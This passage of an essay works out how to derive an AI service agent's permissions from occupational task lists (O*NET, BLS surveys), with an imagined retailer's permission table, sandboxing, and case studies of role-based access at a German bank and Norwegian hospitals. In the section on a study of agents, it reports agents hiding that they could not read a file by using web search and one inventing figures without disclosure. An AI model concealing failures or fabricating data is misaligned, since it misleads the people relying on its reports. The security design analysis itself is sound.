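The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids some of these difficulties by asking about one job at one employer. If a restaurant has 20 waiters doing identical work, they count as one job. The bureau defines a job's critical function as its main purpose and the primary factor in its pay. Critical tasks are the activities workers must perform to carry out that function.

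The bureau's field economists interview a manager, a human-resources specialist or the owner, usually with a task list from the employer. They use the list to identify the job's demands in four areas: physical effort, surrounding conditions, education and experience, and mental requirements. They count a demand only if it is required for a critical task. At the retailer, the critical function might be resolving customers' problems with their orders, and issuing refunds would be a critical task if clerks must do it to resolve those problems. Watering the office plants would not be a critical task, even if the clerks always did it.

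There is no percentage threshold here, so a task that only one employer in ten requires can still be critical at that employer. But the answer depends on one person's account, usually someone who doesn't do the work. Employers have less motive to exaggerate in the survey than in a lawsuit, because the bureau keeps their answers confidential and uses them only for statistics. A manager can still be mistaken about what happens at the service desk.

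The survey records only what the employer requires. If a job requires a bachelor's degree and the worker has a doctorate, the economist records a bachelor's degree. If the retailer applied this rule to an agent, it wouldn't treat programming as part of a clerk's job merely because the model can program. But the rule gives the retailer no reason to remove that ability, just as it gives an employer no reason to object to the doctorate.

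The bureau also records how workers do the job without accommodations, because not every employer could offer the same ones. If a clerk does sums in her head, an agent that needs a calculator for them would need a basis other than the survey for that permission.

The bureau publishes figures such as the percentage of workers in an occupation who must lift a certain weight, but not a list of each occupation's critical tasks, so its data is of limited help to the retailer. The retailer could still use the bureau's method to write its own list, starting from what it pays its clerks to achieve.

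Even good percentages don't show which demands occur together. About 34.1% of US workers have jobs that take a month or less to learn, and 29.3% have sedentary jobs. If the two were unrelated, 10% of workers would have jobs with both features, but the figure from the bureau's records of individual jobs is 3.6%. Combinations matter for permissions too, because a clerk who can both change a customer's bank details and issue refunds could send herself money, which she couldn't do with either permission alone. The retailer may know that each task is common in the occupation without knowing whether employers let the same person do both.

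### The job as performed and as generally performed

The Social Security Administration funds the survey because it has to judge whether people with disabilities can still work. It pays about $14 billion a month in disability benefits to 10.6 million people of working age. It has mainly based its decisions on the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a catalogue with data mostly from the 1970s, and it needs newer information on how hard jobs are to learn and how much strength they take. The survey therefore covers lifting and standing in detail but has nothing about which records a worker may open.

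The Social Security Administration's *SSR 24-2p* (2024) explains how officials decide whether a disability claimant can still do her past work. They first establish what she can do despite her impairments. At the fourth of five steps, they ask whether she could still do work she has done in the past five years, either as she actually performed it or as employers across the country generally require it. If she could do it either way, she isn't disabled under the rules. Her own account is the main evidence of how she performed the job. To establish what employers generally require, officials can use published descriptions of occupations or ask a vocational expert.

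The two versions can lead to different answers. In a case on FindLaw, a vocational expert testified that a former waitress and bartender could do that work as it is generally done, but not as she had done it. The administrative law judge denied her benefits in August 2022. The general version can also be enough on its own. Staff instructions from the Social Security Administration (2024) say that if a claimant can do the work on ordinary full-time hours, staff don't need to evaluate the part-time or overtime schedule the claimant actually worked.

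The job as the retailer's own clerks perform it is the better basis for an agent's permissions, with the general version of the job as a check. Accepting either version makes sense for deciding whether somebody could earn a living, but granting an agent everything in either version could give it access that no clerk at the retailer has ever needed. Granting only what appears in both would exclude any duty peculiar to the shop. If the retailer's clerks approve their own refunds and clerks elsewhere don't, that is a reason to look into the practice before letting an agent do the same.

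### Composite jobs

Some jobs match no single occupation, so they cannot be compared with a general version of the job. Lawyers call these composite jobs. In *The composite job*, the disability lawyer Gates (2015) gives the example of a nurse supervisor who also worked as a nurse. Neither occupation's listing would cover both supervision and patient care.

SSR 24-2p replaced SSR 82-61, which had addressed composite jobs, but it doesn't mention them. It tells officials to get a separate description of each job a claimant held, which doesn't help when one job contains two occupations. Whether a job counts as composite can matter a great deal to a claimant. In a case before the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a judge had found that a claimant named Finch could do her past work as a "cleaner", both as she had performed it and as people generally do. Once her claim reached federal court, she argued for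 the first time that the job had been a composite, which would have made the general description of a cleaner the wrong comparison.

Agents seem likely to hold composite positions often, because adding a duty to an agent is easy. The retailer might start with a customer service agent, then have it also chase late suppliers and update the stock records. No single occupation in O\*NET would cover all three duties. The combined core tasks of a service clerk, a buyer and a stock clerk would cover them, but would also include many tasks the agent doesn't do, since it does only a few of the buyer's tasks. The retailer would have to choose individual tasks from each list, or divide the work among several agents whose positions are easier to match to an occupation.

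### Old data and new sources

Social Security considers only the last five years of a claimant's work, down from 15 (Federal Register, 2024). In *Work Experience as a Vocational Factor* (2025), the Social Security Administration assumes that most jobs change gradually, so after five years it is no longer realistic to expect the old skills to apply.

O\*NET's ratings are often older than that. According to O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page, the programme resurveyed about 100 occupations in most years from 2004 to 2024. At that rate, surveying them all would take roughly nine years. By the end of 2025, 119 of the 895 occupations it had surveyed had been surveyed only once. The pace has since picked up, and O\*NET's *What's New?* page reports new task ratings for 205 occupations in August 2026 alone. Each task statement is dated, so the retailer can at least check how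 old its own occupation's tasks are.

The Occupational Requirements Survey is newer but has gaps. By 2024 it had complete figures on learning time and physical exertion for 257 of 831 occupations, although those 257 employ about three-quarters of all workers. In a public comment, the vocational software firm SkillTRAN (2025) doubted that, without changing how it collects the data, the Bureau of Labor Statistics could finish the rest even in a cycle extended to eight years. The firm wanted the bureau to try working with private job analysts.

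When the National Research Council reviewed O\*NET in 2010, its panel knew of no close substitute (*Uses in Research*, 2010). The panel did point to two research surveys that measured tasks for each respondent and not just for each occupation, a level of detail lost in O\*NET's averages. The Occupational Requirements Survey, which began collecting its first full set of samples in 2015, now gathers information job by job but publishes it by occupation.

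Job advertisements are another new source. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus to Build Public Use Aggregate*, criticise O\*NET for small samples and infrequent updates, and offer software that extracts O\*NET-style information from online postings. Putka and two colleagues accept that postings are more current and reveal differences within an occupation, but object that they are partly marketing and follow no common standard. One of them works at O\*NET's own development centre, so they aren't neutral, but the objection is a good one. Employers trying to attract applicants have little reason to list the dull parts of a job, and an agent needs permissions for those too.

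O\*NET has also begun to use AI in its updates. *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* describes new drone-related tasks in 55 occupations, which came from a source that combines AI with human experts. The task ratings in the August 2026 release still came from workers and experts.

Relying on workers' answers could become a problem if agents take over part of an occupation. Once an agent issues all the refunds, the remaining clerks may truthfully mark refunds as irrelevant to their work. If the share who mark refunds as relevant falls below 67%, refunds will become a supplemental task. A retailer that grants permissions only for core tasks would then withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds, even though the agent issues all of them.

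## Turning one occupation's task list into an agent's permissions

The online retailer's service clerks belong to the occupation that O\*NET calls customer service representatives, which employed about 2.8 million people in the US in 2024. Under the official definition, representatives give "basic or scripted information" to answer routine questions, and may resolve general complaints. O\*NET lists 13 task statements for the occupation. The retailer can turn these into permissions for its agent, although most of the decisions involved depend on the retailer rather than the occupation.

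The example below uses real tasks and ratings, but the retailer, its working arrangements and its limits are imaginary. Nobody has run an agent with the resulting permissions.

### Choosing the tasks

Eight of the 13 tasks are enough to show the method. In shortened form, customer service representatives:

1. confer with customers to give information, take orders, cancel accounts or get details of complaints;
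2. keep records of their dealings with customers;
3. contact customers to answer inquiries or tell them the result of a claim;
4. determine charges, collect payments or arrange billing;
5. refer unresolved grievances to the right department;
6. resolve complaints by exchanging goods, refunding money or adjusting bills;
7. review insurance policies to see whether they cover a loss;
8. examine information to judge whether a complaint is valid.

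The retailer first removes from the list any tasks its own clerks don't do. It removes the insurance task because it sells no insurance, and the task of collecting payments because the website charges the customer's card before any clerk sees the order.

Other tasks need trimming. The task of conferring with customers includes four activities, but the shop's clerks do only two of them. They give information and take down complaints, while customers place orders and close accounts on the website. When something arrives broken, the clerks can refund the money, but the warehouse sends replacements. Nobody adjusts bills, since customers pay in advance.

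When a duty is disputed, US courts also start by asking whether the employer actually requires people in the position to perform it. The retailer should answer that question from its case records, because it may have copied its written job description from somewhere else. For example, SHRM's template for employers, *Customer Service Representative*, includes entering orders, which this retailer's clerks never do.

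The O\*NET list can also leave out tasks that the job includes. The clerks freeze an account when a thief seems to be placing orders on it, but none of the 13 statements covers that, so the retailer has to add it.

### Why refunds are only supplemental

O\*NET's "core" label would have been a poor guide to these choices. Virginia Career VIEW's *Customer Service Representatives*, from a state careers service that uses O\*NET's data, lists seven of the 13 tasks as core and six as supplemental. The first five tasks above, including collecting payments, are core. Refunds are supplemental, regardless of the invented ratings used earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, however, lists handling returns or complaints among representatives' typical duties.

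Singulariki's *Obtain and examine all relevant information to assess validity of complaints*, part of an independent website that republishes O\*NET's data, gives the refund task a mean importance of 4.2 out of 5. Collecting payments also scores 4.2, and referring grievances, another core task, scores 4.1. The lowest-rated of the 13 tasks scores 3.2, above the 3.0 that a core task needs. Unless the ratings changed between the two O\*NET releases that these websites use, the refund task must have missed core status because fewer than 67% of respondents considered it relevant to their work. It is unclear how far below 67% the figure was.

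Task relevance varies widely within this occupation. About 56% of respondents say investigating whether complaints are valid is relevant to their job, compared with 82% in Singulariki's *Keep records of customer interactions or transactions* and 41% in Singulariki's *Compare disputed merchandise with original requisitions and information from invoices*, a task that includes preparing invoices for returned goods. The mix of employers is a likely reason. The task statements mention insurance policies and utility bills, and someone who answers the phone for a power company doesn't handle returned goods, which are routine for an online shop.

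### Operation, object and limit

The retailer has to rewrite each task as an operation, an object and a limit, because a payment system can't check a request against a phrase like "resolve customers' complaints". For example, the agent may refund (the operation) this customer's order (the object) up to $50 (the limit).

The limit takes the most care. If the payment system compared each refund with $50 separately, the agent could pay out $200 in four parts. A better rule counts what the shop has already refunded. When the agent is dealing with customer $c$ and requests a refund of $a$ dollars on order $x$, the payment system should check that

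$$\text{owner}(x) = c \quad \text{and} \quad a + r(x) \le 50$$

where $r(x)$ is the sum already refunded on that order.

Limiting the agent to "this customer's orders" also requires software outside the model to determine who $c$ is. If the agent fills in the customer number itself, a stranger who gives somebody else's name and order number may persuade it to open that person's order. The website should instead supply the number from the customer's login, so that nothing written in the conversation can change it.

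Applied to the eight tasks and the added duty, the method gives the following permissions.

| Task | Label and importance | Operation | Object | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confer with customers | Core, 4.7 | Read | Product and policy pages | Published pages |
| | | Read | Orders | This customer's orders |
| Keep records | Core, 4.5 | Add | Case notes | This case, no editing or deleting |
| Contact customers | Core, 4.2 | Send | Email | This customer's address on file |
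| Collect payments | Core, 4.2 | None | | Struck: the website does it |
| Refer grievances | Core, 4.1 | Open | Tickets | Supervisors and the warehouse |
| Refund, exchange or adjust | Supplemental, 4.2 | Refund | Orders | This customer's, $50 per order in total, to the original card |
| Review insurance | Supplemental, 4.0 | None | | Struck: the shop sells none |
| Investigate complaints | Supplemental, 3.2 to 3.6 | Read | Delivery records | Parcels in this customer's orders |
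| Freeze accounts | Not in O\*NET's list | Freeze | Accounts | This customer's, for one hour unless a supervisor extends it |
| Supporting permission | None | Read | Messages and photos | This conversation |
| Supporting permission | None | Read | Earlier case notes | This customer's cases |
| Supporting permission | None | Calculate | Numbers | Arithmetic only |

(Singulariki ranks the investigation task between tasks rated 3.6 and 3.2, hence the range.)

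No task statement covers the three supporting permissions. Lists of duties usually omit reading a customer's message because it is assumed, but an agent needs permission to do it. The agent also needs access to the earlier notes, or it might promise a customer something that a colleague refused the day before. None of the 13 official task statements mentions email, although 83% of O\*NET's respondents in this occupation use it every day.

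O\*NET's list of the software that representatives use is a poor starting point for an agent's permissions. It includes customer databases and email, but because it combines many kinds of employer, it also includes accounting, human-resources and medical coding software. Knowing the product also isn't enough to set a permission, since the same customer database may let one account read a single record and another export them all.

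O\*NET's general work activities are even broader. "Working with Computers", for example, covers using computers "to program, write software, set up functions, enter data, or process information". A clerk who only types in addresses fits that description. If the retailer treated this activity as a permission, its service agent would get the code tool.

### What the agent doesn't get, and how it asks for more

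The agent can take only the actions listed in the table. It can't open another customer's orders, export the customer list, email a third party, send a refund to a new card or refund more than $50 on an order. The system refuses these actions by default, but listing them gives the retailer specific cases to test. An account that can read one order can often read all of them because whoever set it up never restricted it, and the quickest way to check is to try opening another customer's order from the agent's account.

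Suppose a customer wants $180 back for a broken coffee machine. The agent opens a ticket for a supervisor with the order number, the sum and the reason. The supervisor should see the order record and the customer's photo next to the agent's summary, because the summary may only repeat what a dishonest customer wrote. If she approves, the payment system allows one refund of $180 on that order, and the permission lapses when the case closes. A permission granted for one piece of work and withdrawn afterwards is called task-scoped. The approval has to come from an account that the agent can't use, or the agent could approve its own requests.

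Human clerks already refer requests they can't handle. O\*NET's tasks for representatives include referring unresolved grievances, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists referring customers to supervisors or more experienced colleagues, and SHRM's template includes passing on whatever is beyond their knowledge. The job definition therefore provides a route for requests that exceed the agent's permissions. The retailer still has to set the $50 limit sensibly. If half of all refunds exceed it, the supervisor will spend her day on tickets and may start approving them unread. Records of past refunds by human clerks would show how large most claims are.

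### Three rules compared

The retailer could have based the agent's permissions on all the listed tasks, on the core tasks alone, or on its own position. We can compare these rules by counting each operation on one kind of object as one permission and excluding the three supporting permissions, which every rule would need.

If the retailer takes the statements literally, the eight tasks produce 14 permissions. Conferring with customers accounts for four (reading product pages, reading orders, entering orders and closing accounts), resolving complaints for three (refunds, replacements and adjusted bills), and billing for two (charging a card and issuing a bill). The other five tasks add one each (notes, email, tickets, insurance policies and delivery records).

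| Rule | Permissions granted | Over-grants | Under-grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tasks | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| Core tasks only | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| The retailer's own position | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the other two rules are measured against the position. An over-grant, the opposite of an under-grant, is a permission the position doesn't need. Granting permissions for every task gives the agent seven permissions it doesn't need and omits only one that it does, the power to freeze an account.

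Under the core-only rule, an agent could charge customers' cards and close their accounts but couldn't refund a cracked kettle. The rule looks close to the right answer only when judged by the totals, nine and eight.

These counts are crude. Treating a bill and a card charge as one operation would change the totals, and reading a product page has the same weight as charging a card. The counts also ignore limits. Permission to read one customer's orders and permission to read every order the shop has taken each count as one, although that difference probably matters more than anything else in the table.

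### Matching tools to tasks by machine

Writing such a table by hand is feasible for one role, but repeating the work for two hundred would be tedious. A language model could predict the permissions instead. Researchers have already linked tools to task statements on a large scale, though they did so to measure what agents do.

Stein collected tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents, and had a language model choose one O\*NET task for each tool. The full list of tasks was too long for the model's input, so the model chose in three stages. It assigned the tool to one of 12 broad clusters of tasks, then to one of the narrower clusters inside it (400 in all), and finally to a single task. The paper says that 2,060 tasks, or about 11% of the total, ended up with at least one tool, but its next sentence gives the number as 1,874.

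To check the matches, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model's choice of broad cluster 78% of the time. The other 22% can't all be the model's mistakes, because the people often disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.32. Stein concentrates on the 12 clusters and considers the two lower levels less reliable, because O\*NET's tasks are very specific and many tools are broad.

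That is reasonable for tracking trends, but the retailer needs the bottom level, because knowing that a tool belongs to office administration doesn't settle whether a service agent should have it. The collection also has relatively few tools for the retailer's kind of work. Office and administrative occupations, which include customer service, account for 2.9% of the tools and 1.1% of downloads, compared with 65.8% and 92% for computing and mathematics.

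*Who Delegates to AI?* uses skill files from GitHub, which contain instructions that people give their agents. Each file has a short description of what the skill does, followed by detailed steps for doing it. The researchers began with 3.8 million files. They dropped those they couldn't retrieve, those with no instructions or a very short description, and those not in English, then used a language model to remove the ones unrelated to work. After they deleted duplicates, 887,568 remained. They used another model to convert each description and each task statement into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the description vectors were to the task vectors. They averaged these similarity scores for each occupation, giving more weight to important tasks.

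By this measure, people have built agents mainly for occupations whose tasks AI is technically able to do, not those that earlier automation research considered most at risk. The score rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that require at least a master's degree. The same patterns appeared in a separate collection of skills from the marketplace of Manus, an agent developer, so they are less likely to be an accident of the GitHub sample. However, similarity is a matter of degree, so an error rate like Stein's doesn't apply directly. The researchers intend the index for comparing occupations, not as an absolute measure.

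Both methods match topics, so neither can establish that a task needs a tool. A skill that drafts sympathetic replies to customers who want refunds would match the refund task very closely, yet it needs no access to payments. A tool that exports every customer's history to a spreadsheet fits "keep records of customer interactions" well, but the clerk only has to add a note. The researchers who studied skill files chose the short descriptions because, like task statements, they cover what the agent does and not how it does it. The tools a task needs would appear in the detailed steps.

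Stein's rule of assigning each tool to only one task makes counting simple, but a tool can serve many tasks. An email tool serves half the rows in the retailer's table, and under this rule the model might assign it to a secretary's task and to none of the clerk's.

### The task names an outcome, not the means

A more basic problem, which also affects the handwritten table, is that a task statement describes an outcome but not how to achieve it. A clerk may issue a refund through a payment screen, but a program could produce the same refund by sending a command straight to the database. Employers have rarely needed to specify the method because clerks use the applications on their desks. An agent may use a method that no clerk would, so permissions modelled on the clerk's applications might block useful work or fail to cover what the agent does.

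In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) measured how differently people and agents do the same work. They set 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and building a company's landing page. They hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task and recorded them working, which produced 48 recordings. They recorded another 64 by running four agents on every task. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different models. A language model grouped the keystrokes, clicks and commands into steps, such as cleaning the data, and matched people's steps with agents' steps. The researchers corrected the matches by hand.

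Human and agent workflows shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. The workflows of people who worked without AI had about the same overlap with each other, 84.0%.

The agents used different tools from people, however. People made slides in PowerPoint and processed data in Excel, among other applications, while the agents used code 93.8% of the time, even for slides and graphic design. When the researchers compared finer steps, the agents' work matched 34.9% of what people did with code and 7.1% of what people did without it.

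This complicates deriving permissions from tasks. A task statement describes work at roughly the level where people and agents do the same things, but permissions apply to tools, and people and agents use different ones. The retailer's table has no code tool because clerks don't program, so it may rule out the way its agent would normally work.

However, the study doesn't show that agents need code. All of them could also click and type in ordinary applications, so the 93.8% measures what they chose when both options were open. None of the 16 tasks was customer service, where much of the work is reading and replying. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, a gap that has probably narrowed since. Still, on the tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, and few deployers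 would want to give up that speed by making an agent click through menus.

Some of the failures also matter for permissions. One agent struggled to extract figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. Wang and colleagues found that agents mostly used web search in this way, to hide that they couldn't read a file. A retailer might grant web search so that its agent can look up a product manual, and then find the agent using another website to answer questions about the retailer's own kettle.

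### Permissions on outcomes, and a sandbox for the means

The retailer can answer much of the objection by controlling the results of the agent's actions more than its methods. The refund rule already does this. The payment system checks the order and the amount in the same way whether the agent did the arithmetic directly or wrote code to do it. This works only if the refund tool is the agent's only access to the money. If the agent also had a password for the payment database, it could bypass the $50 limit.

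To keep programs from doing harm, the retailer could run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The sandbox would have no network connection, no passwords and no data except what the agent passes in for the job. To split a refund over three part-shipments, the agent would pass in three prices and get three refund amounts back. It would still have to request the refunds through the payment system, which would apply the usual limit. A program meant to copy the customer table to an outside server would fail because the sandbox would contain neither the table nor a network connection.

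With a sandbox, the retailer can check what a program could reach instead of deciding whether programming is part of a clerk's job. If a program could reach only three prices, the retailer could replace the calculator in the last row of the table with a full programming language without giving the agent any new power over customers' money or data. The job then determines which outcomes the agent may bring about, and the sandbox limits how it does so, which the task statements leave out.

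An agent in a sandbox without network access can't download software packages. Wang and colleagues found that most of their agents began some tasks by installing them. The retailer would have to preinstall the packages the agent is likely to need and accept that it will sometimes lack one.

Controlling outcomes also works only where a system can check them. A payment system can compare a refund with a limit, but it can't determine whether the refund is deserved. In Wang and colleagues' study, one agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it put invented but plausible figures in a spreadsheet without disclosing this. A service agent that similarly invented details of a damage claim could issue an undeserved $38 refund and stay within its limit.

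The retailer can prevent some of this by changing the tool so that the agent names the damaged item and the payment system looks up the price. The agent then can't make up a sum. This works for a cracked kettle, which has a price, but not for a scratched lid, because somebody has to decide what the scratch is worth.

A sandbox also doesn't keep data from the agent itself, which can put anything it has read into an email. The limits in the table contain most of that risk, because the agent can read only one customer's orders and write only to that customer. The earlier case notes are an exception, since a clerk may have written there that she suspects the customer of fraud. The retailer would have to keep such remarks in a separate file that the agent has no permission to read.

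## A bank and hospitals that tied staff access to job roles

The online retailer could write one service agent's permissions by hand in a table of a dozen rows. Dresdner Bank, a German bank with 50,659 employees, had to set access for about 40,000 people, and from 1990 it derived that access from their personnel records. *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* (Schaad, Moffett and Jacob, 2001) describes the system and includes figures that companies usually keep secret. Hospitals have tried a similar approach to controlling access to medical records, and in Norway researchers and government auditors have checked how well it worked. Both cases concern people rather than AI agents, but they show what happens when thousands of staff have to work within job-based limits.

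### A role for each rank and function

Before 1990, most of the bank's programs kept their own lists of who could do what, and administrators had to enter each employee's rights program by program. The bank couldn't find a suitable product to buy, so it built a central system called FUB, short for *Funktionale Berechtigung* (roughly, "functional authorisation"). FUB assigned permissions to roles, and staff could get permissions only through a role.

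A role in FUB combined an official position, such as Clerk or Group Manager, with a job function, such as financial analyst or share technician. The bank had 65 positions and 368 functions, which allow 23,920 combinations. Many of these make no sense, such as a secretary who sits on the board, and the bank used about 1,300. There was one role for every 31 users on average, although users were spread unevenly across roles.

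Sharing roles reduces administration. *Making RBAC Work in Dynamic, Fast-Changing Corporate Environments*, an undergraduate thesis (Dimov, 2008), repeats a textbook calculation of the saving. If $n$ people in a job each need the same $k$ permissions, granting them one by one takes $nk$ entries, while using a role takes $n + k$. For 31 people and 20 permissions, that is 620 entries against 51. A role with a single holder saves no entries, so a firm whose agents all do different work would save little administration by using roles.

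Every night the personnel database sent FUB each employee's position, function and organisational unit. To open a customer's savings records, a financial adviser logged in with a smartcard and a password, and the program queried FUB for her access rights. FUB took about 85 milliseconds to return the rights her role carried in that program. For this program it also checked her organisational unit, so she couldn't open accounts at another branch. More than 60 programs worked this way.

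The bank also divided the work of managing access. The personnel department defined the roles and assigned people to them. Each program's administrators defined its rights as numbers (203 meant "create new account" in one program), and a second person had to confirm any change. FUB's own administrators linked roles to programs without knowing what the numbers meant. These controls would have made it hard for any one of these people to give a friend extra access.

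The system was best at withdrawing access. When employees left, their records disappeared from the personnel database and their access rights were removed. Their work was lost too unless someone stepped in to save it. But the database only recorded who held a role and for how long. People at the bank still had to decide what a financial analyst needed to open, and Schaad and colleagues don't measure how many of the resulting rights anyone used. The case shows that a large firm can base access on roles taken from its job structure for a decade, but not that those roles came close to least privilege.

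### Stand-ins, second roles and consultants

Ideally, each employee would have had one role, but the bank allowed up to four because employees covered for colleagues who were ill or on holiday, and some clerks worked at one branch in the morning and another in the afternoon. Unlike the scheme of Sandhu and colleagues, FUB had no sessions in which a user could activate only some roles, so an employee held the rights of all her roles as soon as she logged in.

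Two harmless roles can be dangerous when one person holds both. If one of the retailer's clerks covers for her supervisor, she can request a $180 refund and then approve it herself. With 1,300 roles there are 844,350 possible pairs, far too many to check by hand, although most would never occur. The bank relied on careful administration to avoid the dangerous pairs. It had no rules for covering for a colleague, so nobody could hand over only part of a job or deal properly with one person covering for two.

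Seniority isn't a reliable guide to what access a role needs either. A financial analyst at the rank of Group Manager had all the rights of one at the rank of Clerk, plus a few more. Letting senior roles inherit all the rights of those below them would have been efficient, but Schaad and colleagues warn that a head of division might then get more access than the job needs. In their example of a software firm, a project manager inherits the senior programmer's right to read the code repository and ships bad code before the programmer has released it.

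An agent is an obvious stand-in for absent staff. If the retailer's supervisor goes on holiday, the quickest fix is to add her role to the service agent's account, which recreates the bank's problem. Sessions would help only a little, because the agent could request the refund in one session and approve it in the next. Even a separate account for approvals gives less protection than it seems to if the approver is a second copy of the same agent. Requiring two people works because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but a false story that persuades one copy of a model may well persuade the other.

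The bank's consultants probably resemble agents more closely than its clerks do. Hundreds of them worked there at any time, on projects lasting from a few weeks to several years, and many left and came back. The personnel database didn't include them. FUB's staff created their accounts and assigned programs to them directly, so the same people carried out steps that the bank otherwise kept separate. When a consultant left, the staff usually disabled the account but kept it, which the bank knew was against its own rules.

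Agents are also introduced as part of projects, usually by a technical team, and have no personnel record. To withdraw permissions automatically, as the bank did, the retailer would need a register that gives each agent a role, an owner and an end date, and permissions that expire with the agent's entry.

FUB couldn't express the rule that an employee may sign contracts only up to 100,000 marks, so it couldn't have expressed the retailer's $50 refund limit either. It also couldn't give a right, such as a power of attorney, to one named person. Mergers and reorganisations were a constant burden, because a new structure reached FUB overnight but adapting the access rights took a major effort.

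Dimov argues that "consultant" at an investment bank can't be a role in the usual sense, because consultants need different permissions from one another. "Analyst" likewise covers many kinds of work, and the permissions an employee needs may change with the project or with whom they are covering for. He proposes keeping the job title as the role and letting the exact permissions vary from person to person. This keeps the number of roles small, but somebody still has to work out what each consultant needs.

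### Role mining

The retailer built its permissions from the top down, starting with tasks. Dimov describes a more thorough version in which a firm breaks each job into tasks, breaks each task into sequences of steps, and lists the permissions that each step requires. He thinks this is impractical for an investment bank because its managers are hard to bring together, they may not know exactly what their staff do, and the bank regards the time they spend on this as lost.

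Role mining starts from the other end, with software that infers roles from the permissions people already hold. In one version, the software begins with a table $M$ in which $M_{up} = 1$ if employee $u$ holds permission $p$. It then looks for two smaller tables, $A$ for who belongs to which role and $B$ for what each role carries, such that

$$M_{up} = 1 \iff A_{ur} = 1 \text{ and } B_{rp} = 1 \text{ for some role } r$$

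using as few roles as possible. Finding the smallest number is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Other versions group similar permissions by clustering.

Here is an invented example from the retailer.

| | Read orders | Issue refunds | Export customer list | Change stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
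| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest solution has two roles, one for Ana, Ben and Cleo and one for Dan. Suppose Ana got permission to export the customer list for a single Christmas mailing three years ago, and the IT department later set up Ben's and Cleo's accounts by copying hers. None of them needs that permission now, but the software will still include it in the clerk's role.

According to Dimov, firms commonly copy permissions from one employee to the next and don't remove the ones that people no longer need. An exact solution reproduces $M$, so it keeps every excess permission in the table. Copying makes these mistakes harder to spot, because a permission that many employees hold looks like part of the job. Software that tolerates small mismatches could drop a permission held by one clerk in fifty, but it couldn't tell whether the permission was a leftover or whether the shop trusted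 that one clerk to freeze accounts. Mined roles also tend not to match recognisable jobs. Many researchers therefore favour combining the two approaches, with people checking what the software finds.

If a retailer based an agent's permissions on those its clerks already have, the agent would also get Ana's permission for the Christmas mailing. Copying that agent's configuration to create another would give the second agent the same permission.

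Records of staff activity are a better source than lists of staff permissions. *Classifying Clinical Work Settings Using EHR Audit Logs* examined such records for 24 senior hospital physicians, who each had several clinical responsibilities and performed a median of 2,545 actions a week in the electronic record system. A model used these actions to predict whether a physician was working in a surgical intensive care unit, and scored 0.88 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Useful signs included signing notes, printing handover data and updating diagnoses.

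The 24 physicians shared a job title, but their work differed enough between settings for software to tell the settings apart. That counts against using the title alone to set permissions. However, the study was small and tested only one distinction, and predicting where people work is easier than establishing what access they need. Logs also include unnecessary actions, which in hospitals include reading patients' records without a work-related reason.

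### The minimum necessary rule

US law requires hospitals to do roughly what role mining tries to automate. Under the privacy regulations that implement the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a healthcare provider must identify which staff members, or classes of staff, need patient information to do their work (45 CFR 164.514(d)). For each class, it must identify the categories of information needed and any conditions on access, and it must make reasonable efforts to hold staff to those limits.

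A hospital might decide that billing clerks need treatment codes but not therapy notes, and that nurses need full charts on the condition that the patient is on their ward. The classes of staff work like roles, and the categories of information work like permissions. The conditions matter because a class and a category alone would let every nurse read every chart.

The minimum necessary standard is less strict than its name suggests. A hospital may let doctors and nurses see the whole record if it states and justifies this in its policy, and the standard doesn't apply when one provider discloses information to another for treatment. The hospital also judges for itself what each class of staff needs, just as the retailer has to judge what its agent needs. But the standard requires the hospital to make that decision in advance and separately for each class. A company could do the same for its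 agents without waiting for a law.

### When exceptions become routine

Norwegian hospitals based access on staff roles and departments, then added exception access for needs that the roles' designers didn't foresee. A doctor who needed a record outside her normal access could open it by stating a reason, which the system logged.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on exceptions to its normal access rules. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was also too large to check for misuse, and many of the reasons staff gave for using an exception were predefined or uninformative.

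*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a master's thesis (Hystad, 2014), reports figures for eight hospitals in central Norway from Rostad's later doctoral research. In one month, staff used ordinary exception access 54,096 times, or 17% of all record views, and a separate emergency override only 67 times, or 0.07%.

Those numbers don't fit together. If 54,096 is 17% of the total, there were about 318,000 views, but if 67 is 0.07%, there were only about 96,000. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* may explain why. It cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. If that study used the same logs, then 54,096 and 67 probably count patients, and the 17% is a share of views. Staff would then have used exception access to open the records of more than half of the patients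 in one month.

On either reading, emergencies were rare and most exceptions were for ordinary work. Patients move between departments as their diagnosis changes, and a doctor often needs a record before the patient arrives or after they have left. Rostad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access should follow the often unpredictable process of care and adapt as it changes.

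The logs didn't make up for the loose limits. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, exceptions accounted for about 15% of opened documents, and a third of the heaviest users didn't choose their reason deliberately. Hystad also cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, in which 17.6% admitted having read a record at least once without a professional reason and 26.5% said that missing access had stopped them from doing a task. Access for the same workforce was evidently too broad in some cases and too narrow in others.

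### What the auditors found

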